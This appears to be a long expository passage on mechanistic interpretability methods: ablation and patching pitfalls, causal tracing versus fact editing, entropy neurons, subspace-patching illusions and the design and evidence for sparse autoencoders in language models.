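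The effect of a group of units can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Wang and colleagues could remove any one MLP layer after the first from GPT-2 small and the model still performed the IOI task well, but removing all of them together made it fail. When Zhang and Nanda restored facts in GPT-2 XL, patching three, five or ten neighbouring layers at once gave a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the separate effects. Testing units one at a time can therefore miss an important group.

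Researchers can intervene on a whole group of neurons or on a direction instead of a single neuron, although patching a direction can also produce an effect through a pathway that is normally inactive. Single neurons can still have large effects. In Llama 3 8B, Ahmad and colleagues found that replacing one neuron's activation with its value on the opposite statement removed 52.7% of the model's preference for the right true-or-false verdict.

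Small effects are especially easy to miss when the metric is accuracy, because accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. Suppose the model is choosing between two names and an ablation reduces the correct name's lead from 3 logits to 1. The correct name's probability falls from 95% to 73% and the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.31, but the model still picks that name, so accuracy stays the same.

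Wang and colleagues also tested prompts with an added sentence that repeated the right name. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, but GPT-2 still gave the right name the higher logit on 77% of prompts.

Loss can also miss changes. When the correct answer's lead falls from 10 logits to 8, its probability stays above 99.9% and the loss hardly changes, but the logit difference shows the full drop. But a sensitive metric also picks up effects too small to matter to anyone using the model, so it is best to report the logit difference or loss together with how many answers changed.

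### Finding a fact and changing it

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing the model there should be the best way to change that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could recall. They edited the model with ROME, which changes the output weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as that a Spanish university is in Sweden.

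The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the standard place to edit, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success, even with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact. Success varied more in those tests, so ROME's high scores, which averaged 99% at layer 6, don't seem to be the only reason tracing predicted so little.

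Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact even though only some do, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, because it identifies where the model carries the information during a run, which needn't be the best place to intervene. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly distinguishes where information takes effect, which activation patching finds, from its source, which may be in the weights of an earlier part of the model.

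Later results depend on the model and the kind of edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found that tracing matched the best layers for editing almost perfectly in LLaDA (rank correlation 0.98) but only weakly in another model (0.33). *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combined causal tracing with tests on the weights, and found that the layers it identified were important for making a model forget particular people without forgetting others. The durable edits to athletes' sports described earlier also relied on more than an intervention's effect on the output. So neither a successful edit nor a failed one proves whether researchers have found where a fact is stored.

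### Several circuits can pass the same test

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

One study found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit could be read as a combination of logic gates in an average of about 536 ways, all consistent with the neurons' activations. Starting from a proposed algorithm and looking for neurons that matched it under intervention didn't identify a single explanation either. Two different algorithms both had perfect matches, 159 in total.

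Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer valid explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Increasing size alone didn't solve the problem, since a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Rai and colleagues cite *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), by Xi Chen, Mingyu Jin and others, which shows that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task in language models.

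The circuit count uses a lenient test, since each circuit only has to reproduce the output when everything else is removed. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would probably reject many of the 85 circuits, because a circuit that leaves out a working duplicate behaves differently from the full network once researchers remove the same parts from both. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. But alternative explanations matter a great deal for a safety claim such as "this is the only mechanism that produces the behaviour".

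### What better experiments can fix

Despite these problems, intervening is the only direct way to test whether a model uses what a unit encodes, or to learn which job the full-stop neuron does. Many of the faults above come from particular experimental designs. Zhang and Nanda recommend using real replacement words instead of noise, and measuring logit differences instead of probabilities. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the final normalisation fixed so that it can't magnify what remains.

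Control interventions help separate the effect of losing information from the effect of disturbing the network at all. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares each ablation in an image model with random changes of the same size at the same position. If the random changes do as much damage, the ablation provides little evidence about what the part computes. The same control would be useful for neurons in language models.

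Several interventions together are also much more convincing than one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends showing that patching restores the behaviour, that ablation destroys it, and that both results hold on prompts the researchers didn't use to find the circuit. Checking unrelated abilities adds further evidence. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating certain attention heads can remove a targeted capability, which is more useful than a drop in one task's score with no check on other abilities.

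The strictest test of a proposed circuit is whether it predicts something new. Wang and colleagues based the extra-sentence experiment on their circuit, which finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated. They reasoned that repeating the right name as well should confuse the model. The model chose the wrong name on 23% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated the other name. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the model does on them.

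## When systematic firing and causal relevance disagree

A label such as "baseball neuron" suggests both what activates a neuron and what will happen if someone changes the neuron. Researchers have tested many units both ways and found every combination of results.

| | Changing it has a clear effect | Changing it has little measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on one concept | Groups of face-selective units in image models | Many single units that respond to one class in image classifiers |
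| Has no matching concept | Entropy neurons in the last layer of language models | A few neurons picked at random and tested against an arbitrary concept |

### Selective units that seem not to matter

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the most selective units in image classifiers are also the ones the classifier depends on most. They gave each unit a selectivity index:

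selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most, and μ_other is its average over the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A unit that averages 3 on aeroplanes and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the loss rose on test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the selective units tended to matter less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. A larger network trained on ImageNet, a photograph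 collection with 1,000 classes, didn't depend more on its selective units either.

This undermines the inference from "the unit fires only on X" to "the network needs the unit". But Morcos and colleagues measured loss across all classes together. If removing a unit ruined one ImageNet class and left the rest unchanged, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) describes an ablation study by Bolei Zhou and others that measured accuracy separately for each class, and found that accuracy on particular classes depended mostly on a small number of units. Morcos and colleagues also caution that they tested selectivity for whole classes, so their results may not apply to units that respond to narrower features.

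Redundancy is another reason a selective unit can seem unimportant. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reviews follow-up work in which ablating single units confirmed the original result, but ablating more and more units together suggested that selectivity helps.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives an example from a language model with a specially designed feed-forward layer. One unit distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating it changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, the unit used for the Pythia loss figures. The researchers then removed the direction for this distinction from the layer's output, which removes it from every unit that carries it. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same length. For a unit that detects sentence boundaries, removing the corresponding direction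 raised the loss 228 times as much as removing a random one. These ratios don't show how much the loss rose in absolute terms, and an ordinary MLP layer may behave differently. But the algebra of shared neurons predicts this result for a feature spread over many units. The unit's firing is good evidence that the model is using the feature, even though the model doesn't need that unit.

### Units that pass both tests

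In *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (2020), David Bau and others found units with a clear meaning whose manipulation changed the model's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this finding with the results of Morcos and colleagues. It concludes that researchers should treat the idea that a single neuron explains a behaviour as a hypothesis, which may hold for one behaviour and fail for another.

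Face-selective units are a more recent example. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words in image models trained without category labels. Removing the units for different categories impaired recognition in different ways. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), activating face-selective units biased the model towards perceiving faces whatever the image showed, and suppressing the most selective 10% impaired its perception of faces.

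Both studies of face units changed whole groups of units and looked at the categories those units respond to, while Morcos and colleagues changed one unit at a time and looked at overall loss. The results therefore conflict less than they seem to, and much of the difference may come from experimental design.

The outcome researchers measure also matters. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, identified face-, body- and scene-selective units in 36 trained image models. They removed all of these units and used the remaining ones to predict how regions of the human brain respond to photographs. The removal didn't hurt the predictions, and the selective units alone didn't predict the responses well. Because the test measured predictions of human brain activity, it doesn't show whether the models' own answers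 depend on the selective units.

Dipani and Ratan Murty also point out that calling a unit "selective" is a weak claim. A unit counts as face-selective whether it responds only to faces or responds to everything and slightly more to faces.

### Neurons that change confidence

Entropy neurons affect a language model's output without favouring any particular word. They sit in the last MLP layer and have unusually large output weights, yet they barely change the tokens' scores relative to each other. Training usually penalises large weights, so we would expect these weights to shrink if they did nothing. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains what these neurons do.

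The final step of GPT-2 small turns the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 50,257 token scores. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along about a dozen directions in the stream that have little direct effect on those scores. But their output makes the stream larger, so LayerNorm, which scales the stream before this step, divides by a larger number and all the scores shrink together.

Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens with scores of 4 and 2, which gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If an entropy neuron halves both scores, the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The first token is still more likely, but the model is less confident in it.

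To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues studied six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average, first letting LayerNorm's divisor change and then holding it fixed. Holding it fixed removed a substantial part of the effect for the entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for the random neurons. The researchers found similar neurons in models from several other families, including Llama 2 7B. When a text repeats an earlier passage, these neurons make the model less confident about continuing the repetition, which limits the loss if the text diverges.

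Reading the excerpts that activate an entropy neuron wouldn't reveal any of this, and some ablation experiments would miss it too. An experiment that counts changed answers would show almost no effect, because the top token usually stays the same. One that holds the final normalisation fixed, as Rushing and Nanda suggest for reducing self-repair, would remove the route through which these neurons act.

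Stolfo and colleagues chose these neurons by their output weights, not by what activates them, so some may still turn out to fire on a describable property such as repetition. Even then, a reader could not infer from the label "fires on repeated text" that the neuron lowers the model's confidence.

### What picks out the neurons that matter

The remaining combination, with no matching concept and little effect, is probably the most common for single units. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) notes that most of the units Morcos and colleagues ablated had little impact on accuracy, and raises the question of what predicts a unit's importance if selectivity doesn't.

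One possible sign that a neuron is causally important is that another model has learned a matching neuron. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matched the MLP neurons of Pythia 160M with those of GPT-2 and found 2,672 with a counterpart, about 7% of the total. Setting these to zero made Pythia much worse at predicting ordinary text, and did disproportionately more damage than zeroing the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers. The experiment used no labels, so it can't show whether the important neurons stand for single concepts.

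### Testing the same explanations both ways

The studies so far mostly examined the units themselves. Huang and colleagues used both observation and intervention to test written explanations of neurons, which GPT-4 had produced for GPT-2 XL in OpenAI's project.

For the observational test, they sampled 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% by their count. They counted a neuron as firing whenever its activation was above zero. For each explanation, they used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit it and to write a sentence containing each one. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to classify whether that text fit the explanation.

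On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the text that matched their explanations (precision), and 50% of the text that activated them matched the explanations (recall). The average F1 was 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons, F1 was 0.00, so the explanations do contain information about their neurons. But among these high-scoring explanations, a higher GPT-4 score didn't go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

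Some of the errors suggest what the neuron was responding to. One neuron labeled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it missed days of the week that didn't follow "on". Another, labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded about as strongly to words for large changes. Most often, though, the extra text a neuron fired on was unrelated to its label but formed a coherent concept of its own, as we would expect if several features share a neuron.

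Huang and colleagues also trained probes to predict each concept from several neurons at once:

| Neurons in the probe | F1, neurons with similar explanations | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Choosing 16 neurons by their explanations was hardly better than choosing 16 at random, so information about these concepts is evidently available from many places in a layer.

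The intervention test covered broader groups of neurons, so the two tests don't give a pair of results for each neuron. Huang and colleagues wrote tasks that depend on common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations. One location task was to complete "The capital of Canada is". They then copied activations from a prompt about one country into a prompt about another and checked whether the model gave the first country's capital. Each task had 256 pairs of prompts, and GPT-2 XL could complete every prompt correctly without intervention.

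The researchers ranked the neurons in a layer by GPT-4's explanations, by how strongly each neuron's activation correlated with the relevant tokens in the task, and at random. They then copied the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. On most tasks, ranking by the explanations did about as well as random order. On numbers, it beat random order but still did far worse than ranking by correlation. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by correlation accounted for 80% of the effect of patching the whole layer.

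So firing predicted causal relevance when the researchers measured it on the task's own inputs and looked at large groups of neurons. The explanations written from a handful of excerpts failed to predict it. The comparison favours the correlation ranking, because the ranking used the same inputs as the test, but the explanations mostly failed to beat even random neurons.

Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron gave the expected answer. Their measure counts only complete changes of answer, so a single neuron could still have a smaller effect. For example, ablating L5N6045 lowers Pythia's confidence in "baseball" but would leave many of its answers unchanged.

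### How a patch can work through an unused route

If a feature is spread over many neurons, it makes sense to patch a direction instead of a neuron. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that this can create a new kind of disagreement, in which a patch has the expected effect even though the model doesn't normally use the direction.

To patch along a direction v of length 1, take the readings p_A and p_B that two inputs give along v, and change the activations on input B to

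act_B + (p_A − p_B)v

This gives B the same reading along v as A and leaves everything at right angles to v alone. Now consider a toy network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units:

- H1 equals x, but its output weight is 0, so the network never uses it.
- H2 is always 0, but its output weight is 2. It is dormant: it would affect the output if anything activated it.
- H3 equals x and has an output weight of 1. This is the unit that does the work.

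Suppose we patch from an input of 1 into an input of −1. H1 differs by 2 between the two inputs, and H2 is 0 in both. The readings along the normalised sum of H1 and H2, (1, 1, 0)/√2, are 1/√2 for the first input and −1/√2 for the second. Their difference is √2, and multiplying it by the direction gives (1, 1, 0), so the patch adds 1 to H1 and 1 to H2.

| Direction patched | H1 | H2 | H3 | Output |
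|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| H1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| H2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| H3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of H1 and H2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Patching along the sum of H1 and H2 gives exactly the same output as patching H3, although H3 still holds the old value. The sum combines a unit that varies but has no effect on the output with one that affects the output but never varies. Someone who saw only the outputs would conclude that the network stores x along this sum.

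MLP layers can contain many such combinations. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per MLP layer but only 768 dimensions in its residual stream, so the output weights cancel activity along at least 2,304 dimensions before it reaches the stream. That activity can still carry information about the input.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where GPT-2 small has to give the name that isn't repeated. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use that to pick the answer. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but isn't part of the known circuit. The researchers searched its activations with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradients to find a direction that, when patched, changes the output as intended.

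Patching the direction reduced the model's average preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer, which includes that direction, slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that later layers can't read shrank the reduction to 13.5%. That part has no effect of its own, so removing it shouldn't matter if the direction is genuine. It was even possible to find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

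Makelov and colleagues also found DAS directions in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL that could change where the model placed a landmark, even though patching the whole layer had a negligible effect. They proved that patching along such a direction corresponds to a small edit of the layer's output weights, of the kind ROME makes. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing didn't find them, since an edit can create a causal path through a layer that doesn't store the fact.

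Their success case is a direction in the residual stream just after layer 8. Patching along it reduced the preference for the right name by 140.7%, so on average the model preferred the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the name-copying heads can't read, and patching the whole stream gave 123.6%. They also confirmed that the expected attention heads write along this direction. They recommend searching in the residual stream because all the information from earlier layers passes through it, so none can bypass the patch.

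### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the dormant routes as facts about how networks represent information, which a good method should be able to discover. Their group developed DAS, and Atticus Geiger is an author of both the DAS paper and the reply.

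Wu and colleagues object that the check can reject a correct direction, because some of the variation that inputs cause in activations will usually lie where later layers can't read it. They illustrate this with H3 in the toy network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an unreadable part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching H3 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5. They calculate that patching the readable part alone gives only 1.8, so the check would classify H3 as an illusion.

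That figure depends on leaving the readable part at its shorter length. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and with that correction the output is 5 again. But the misleading sum of H1 and H2 also gives 5 after the same correction. The toy network has only one output, so the readable part of any direction that affects it points the same way, and every such direction passes the check. The toy example therefore can't show whether the check works, and the evidence from GPT-2 matters more.

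Wu and colleagues' criticisms of that evidence are stronger. The direction in the MLP flipped only about 4% of answers, which they consider a failure to find anything. A direction in the residual stream flipped 70%. A percentage reduction in preference can also exaggerate an effect. For example, if the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference halves even though the probability has barely changed. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may only be able to produce one particular answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

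Those criticisms weaken the claim that DAS often misleads people who use it carefully. They don't show that the model normally uses the direction in the MLP, since both groups agree that the layer contributes almost nothing to this task. The remaining dispute is over whether a patch that works through a dormant route counts as a discovery. It may be one for someone who wants to steer a model, but even a patch that works well this way doesn't show how the model normally reaches its answer.

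### What each kind of evidence licenses

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about models using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. Claims on the lowest rung, association, say that two things occur together. Claims on the second, intervention, say that changing one changes the other. Claims on the third, the counterfactual, say that changing one would have changed the other in a particular case. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one.

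Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may play no part in producing it. An earlier layer could encode something that influences both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations makes the model refuse more often, they affect refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that they are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect extends to new ways of tricking the model. A counterfactual question is which change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that tricked it. The answer can't be extended to other prompts without an account of how the model works.

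Explanations of neurons written by language models usually rest on association. A high score shows that an explanation predicts when a neuron fires, but people treat the explanation as the neuron's meaning. Researchers who study circuits have evidence from interventions, but they often claim to have found the only place where a behaviour happens.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Counterfactuals about a single activation seem easier to check in a language model than in a patient, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with only that activation changed. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to check. To learn what Pythia would have answered if it had not represented Babe Ruth as a baseball player, researchers have to know which change to the activations would remove that representation. In the toy network, patching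 the sum of H1 and H2 gives the expected answer even though it is the wrong change.

Hu and colleagues also distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role when interpreting interventions. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, and the same measured effect can fit several roles. In their example, briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, but singing recovers after permanent damage to that region. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits, so the immediate effect exaggerates the region's own contribution.

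Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a role by first stating the proposed operation, then deriving predictions from it, including which later quantities should change and which should stay the same. The work on entropy neurons followed this pattern. If the neurons act by enlarging the residual stream, holding LayerNorm's divisor constant should remove most of their effect, and it did.

The same approach could show whether L5N6045 computes an athlete's sport or passes on an answer computed earlier. Removing every trace of that answer from the neuron's input should stop it from distinguishing baseball players only if it is passing the answer on. Ablating the neuron can't show which it does, because later layers lose the same signal either way.

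## How sparse autoencoders try to separate shared features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, separate from the language model, that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers don't need to choose which features to look for, whereas distributed alignment search finds a direction for a feature they already have in mind, such as which name in a sentence came first.

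### Encoder, decoder and loss

Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text, record the activations at one place, such as an MLP layer or the residual stream, and train the SAE on the recordings. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder first computes

z = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

Here x is the recorded activation vector and z is a list of numbers, one for each latent (learned unit). Each row of W_e is one latent's reading vector. The biases b_e set how large each latent's weighted sum must be before the latent becomes active, and b_d is a fixed offset. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations:

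x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Each column of W_d is a direction of length 1, which the decoder multiplies by the latent's activation. An SAE usually has many more latents than x has numbers. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i

averaged over the recorded activations. The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² rewards an accurate reconstruction. The sum of the latents' activations, called an L1 penalty, rewards using few latents at low values, and the number λ sets how much this matters relative to accuracy.

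An SAE needs both accurate reconstruction and a sparsity penalty to pick out meaningful directions. In the two-neuron example, it could rebuild the baseball activation (0.8, 0.6) perfectly in two ways: with one latent per neuron, at 0.8 and 0.6, or with a single baseball latent at 1. The penalty is 1.4λ for the pair and λ for the single latent, so training favours the baseball direction. If training used only the penalty, the SAE could minimise it by switching every latent off.

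The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty without making the activations sparser. For example, halving every activation and doubling every direction would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weaker method than those available from compressed sensing, because a more powerful search might recover features that the model's own layers can't use. The SAE's encoder works much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating overlapping features. Training it on billions of activations is also computationally feasible.

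### Three features from two neurons

Suppose training has found the three directions from the earlier example: baseball (0.8, 0.6), goalkeeping (0.6, −0.8) and page headings (1, 0). Suppose also that each latent reads along its own direction. The latents' weighted sums are then dot products:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Baseball latent | Goalkeeping latent | Headings latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
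| Baseball | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Goalkeeping | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Page headings | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

Neuron 1 fires for all three features. No threshold on that neuron can isolate baseball, because any threshold low enough to let baseball through at 0.8 also lets headings through at 1. But a threshold of 0.85 on the latents works for every row. For example, only the baseball latent stays on for a baseball input.

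This depends on the features appearing one at a time and at similar strengths. If baseball has a strength of only 0.8, its latent falls below the threshold. If baseball and goalkeeping appear together, the activations are (1.4, −0.2), and the headings latent is 1.4 although there is no heading. Three features in two dimensions is unusually crowded. In a layer with thousands of neurons, most pairs of directions can overlap far less.

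The encoder can also do better by reading each latent along a vector that differs from the latent's own direction. In the earlier example, the reading vector (0, 1.67) gives zero for headings and a negative value for goalkeeping, so a ReLU isolates baseball without a threshold. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar directions in their trained SAE had reading vectors that tilted away from each other, which reduced the crosstalk. In a replication published with their paper, Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's reading vector and its direction.

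### Shrinkage and how to avoid it

The standard encoder adds a bias before the ReLU and has no separate threshold. A bias of −0.85 sets the headings latent to zero on a baseball input, since 0.8 − 0.85 is negative, but it also lowers the baseball latent from 1 to 0.15. The decoder then reconstructs (0.12, 0.09) instead of (0.8, 0.6).

Larger encoder weights don't fully solve this. Multiplying the weights by 5 and subtracting 4 gives the correct value of 1 when baseball has a strength of 1, but a strength of 1.2 would come out as 2.

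The L1 penalty also shrinks latent activations, even when there is nothing to filter out. For one feature with a true value of 1 and a latent activation of z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the best z is 0.9.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replace the ReLU with a function called JumpReLU, which has a learned threshold θ for each latent:

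JumpReLU(s) = s if s is above θ, and 0 otherwise

With the threshold θ at 0.85, the baseball latent keeps its full value of 1 and the headings latent gives 0. The loss also penalises the number of active latents (an L0 penalty) instead of the sum of their activations, so shrinking an active latent's value no longer lowers the penalty unless the latent turns off.

The threshold is hard to train because moving it slightly usually changes nothing for a given activation vector, so the ordinary gradient is zero. Across many inputs, though, a slightly higher threshold switches off a few barely active latents, which lowers the penalty but usually reduces reconstruction accuracy. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this trade-off from the latents whose sums fall close to their thresholds, and use the estimate as the gradient.

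TopK SAEs use a simpler method, keeping the *k* latents with the largest sums and setting the rest to zero (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*). With *k* set to 1, the baseball input again leaves only the baseball latent active, with a value of 1. The loss needs no sparsity penalty because *k* directly sets the number of active latents. The disadvantage is that every token gets the same number of active latents, whether it is a full stop or the last word of a famous name. The BatchTopK variant fixes only the average number across a batch of tokens.

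Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by keeping each trained SAE's directions and choice of active latents, then finding the activations that would give the best reconstruction. These activations were higher on average than the encoder's for ReLU SAEs, but not for TopK SAEs. Correcting the activations closed only part of the accuracy gap between the two designs, so shrinkage isn't the only weakness of the ReLU design.

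More accurate reconstruction doesn't seem to make the latents easier to understand. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs were at least as accurate as TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents. They were also more accurate than Gated SAEs, which determine whether a latent is active separately from how strongly. Yet people and language models rated randomly chosen latents from the three designs about equally interpretable.

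### The original evidence

Bricken and colleagues made the case for SAEs using a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs of several sizes on 8 billion activation vectors from that layer and focused on one with 4,096 latents. For a few latents, they measured specificity and sensitivity (their terms for precision and recall), and tested whether each latent affects the output as expected and whether it merely duplicates a single neuron.

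They chose concepts that a computer can recognise from the characters alone, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. For each piece of text *s*, they estimated

log(P(*s* | concept) / P(*s*))

which is positive when the text is more likely under the concept than in the training data as a whole. This let them check tens of millions of tokens without human labels.

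Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the Arabic latent. The invented baseball neuron in the earlier base-rate example had a precision of 7% for a concept about as rare.

The latent was much more precise when it was strongly active. Only 25% of the tokens were Arabic when it was barely active, compared with 98% when its activation was above 5. Overlap between directions could produce this pattern, just as baseball gives the headings latent a reading of 0.8 before any threshold is applied. The latent's direction could also be slightly off. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a latent's effect on the output is nearly proportional to its activation, so the weak, less reliable activations matter least. They acknowledge that they have no conclusive argument that this holds in deeper models. A monitor that raises an alarm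 at any activation above zero would still be triggered by the weak ones.

Sensitivity was harder to establish. The correlation between a latent's activation and the test for its feature was 0.74 for Arabic, 0.8 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and only 0.38 for base64. Some of the Arabic misses were on the prefix "al-" ("the"), where a different Arabic latent fired instead. Bricken and colleagues mostly blame their test for the base64 figure, because it also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent. But this also means that a single latent may cover only part of what its label suggests.

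To test the latent's causal effect, the researchers subtracted its contribution from the layer's activations and ran the rest of the model. In their examples, this made the model worse at predicting Arabic text and improved only its predictions of punctuation that other scripts also use. They also gave the model a list of numbers to continue while holding a latent at its highest observed value, and the generated text matched the latent's label. These results are independent evidence for the labels, because the SAE's training used only the activations, not the model's output.

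The Arabic latent was spread across many neurons. Its direction had entries of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the three largest were negative. Only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic text in its top 20 examples, and only in one example. The neuron that best tracked the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. Someone labelling the layer neuron by neuron would probably have missed Arabic. Nanda's replication suggests that this spread is typical. In another one-layer model, about 4% of latents were well explained by a single neuron, another 4% by two to ten, and the remaining 92% were spread more widely.

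Bricken and colleagues say they picked these latents for being easy to analyse. To assess typical latents, they relied on the single-author ratings mentioned earlier. The rater didn't know which units were latents and which were neurons, and used a scale up to 14 that covered both what activates a unit and what it does to the output. The median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, where 0 meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. Claude, Anthropic's language model, also wrote explanations of the units and used them to guess which words each unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where chance would give 50%. These comparisons left out 460 of the 4,096 latents, which never or almost never fired.

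Similar latents also appeared in a second transformer trained from a different random start. The activations of the Arabic latent and its counterpart in the second transformer had a correlation of 0.91. The latents are therefore not just an accident of one training run, but both transformers learned from the same text, so a pattern in that text would show up in both.

### Larger models

In 2024, researchers applied the method to models in commercial use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

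One latent responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, including in photographs, although the SAE was trained only on text. Like the Arabic latent, it was less specific at weaker activations, when it also responded to other bridges and tourist attractions. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the direction can influence the output. However, the model never produces activations that strong by itself, and at that strength the direction may no longer have its usual meaning.

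Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2%, 35% and 65% of latents were dead in the three SAEs, from smallest to largest. A latent for a person mentioned once in a hundred million tokens would probably count as dead too.

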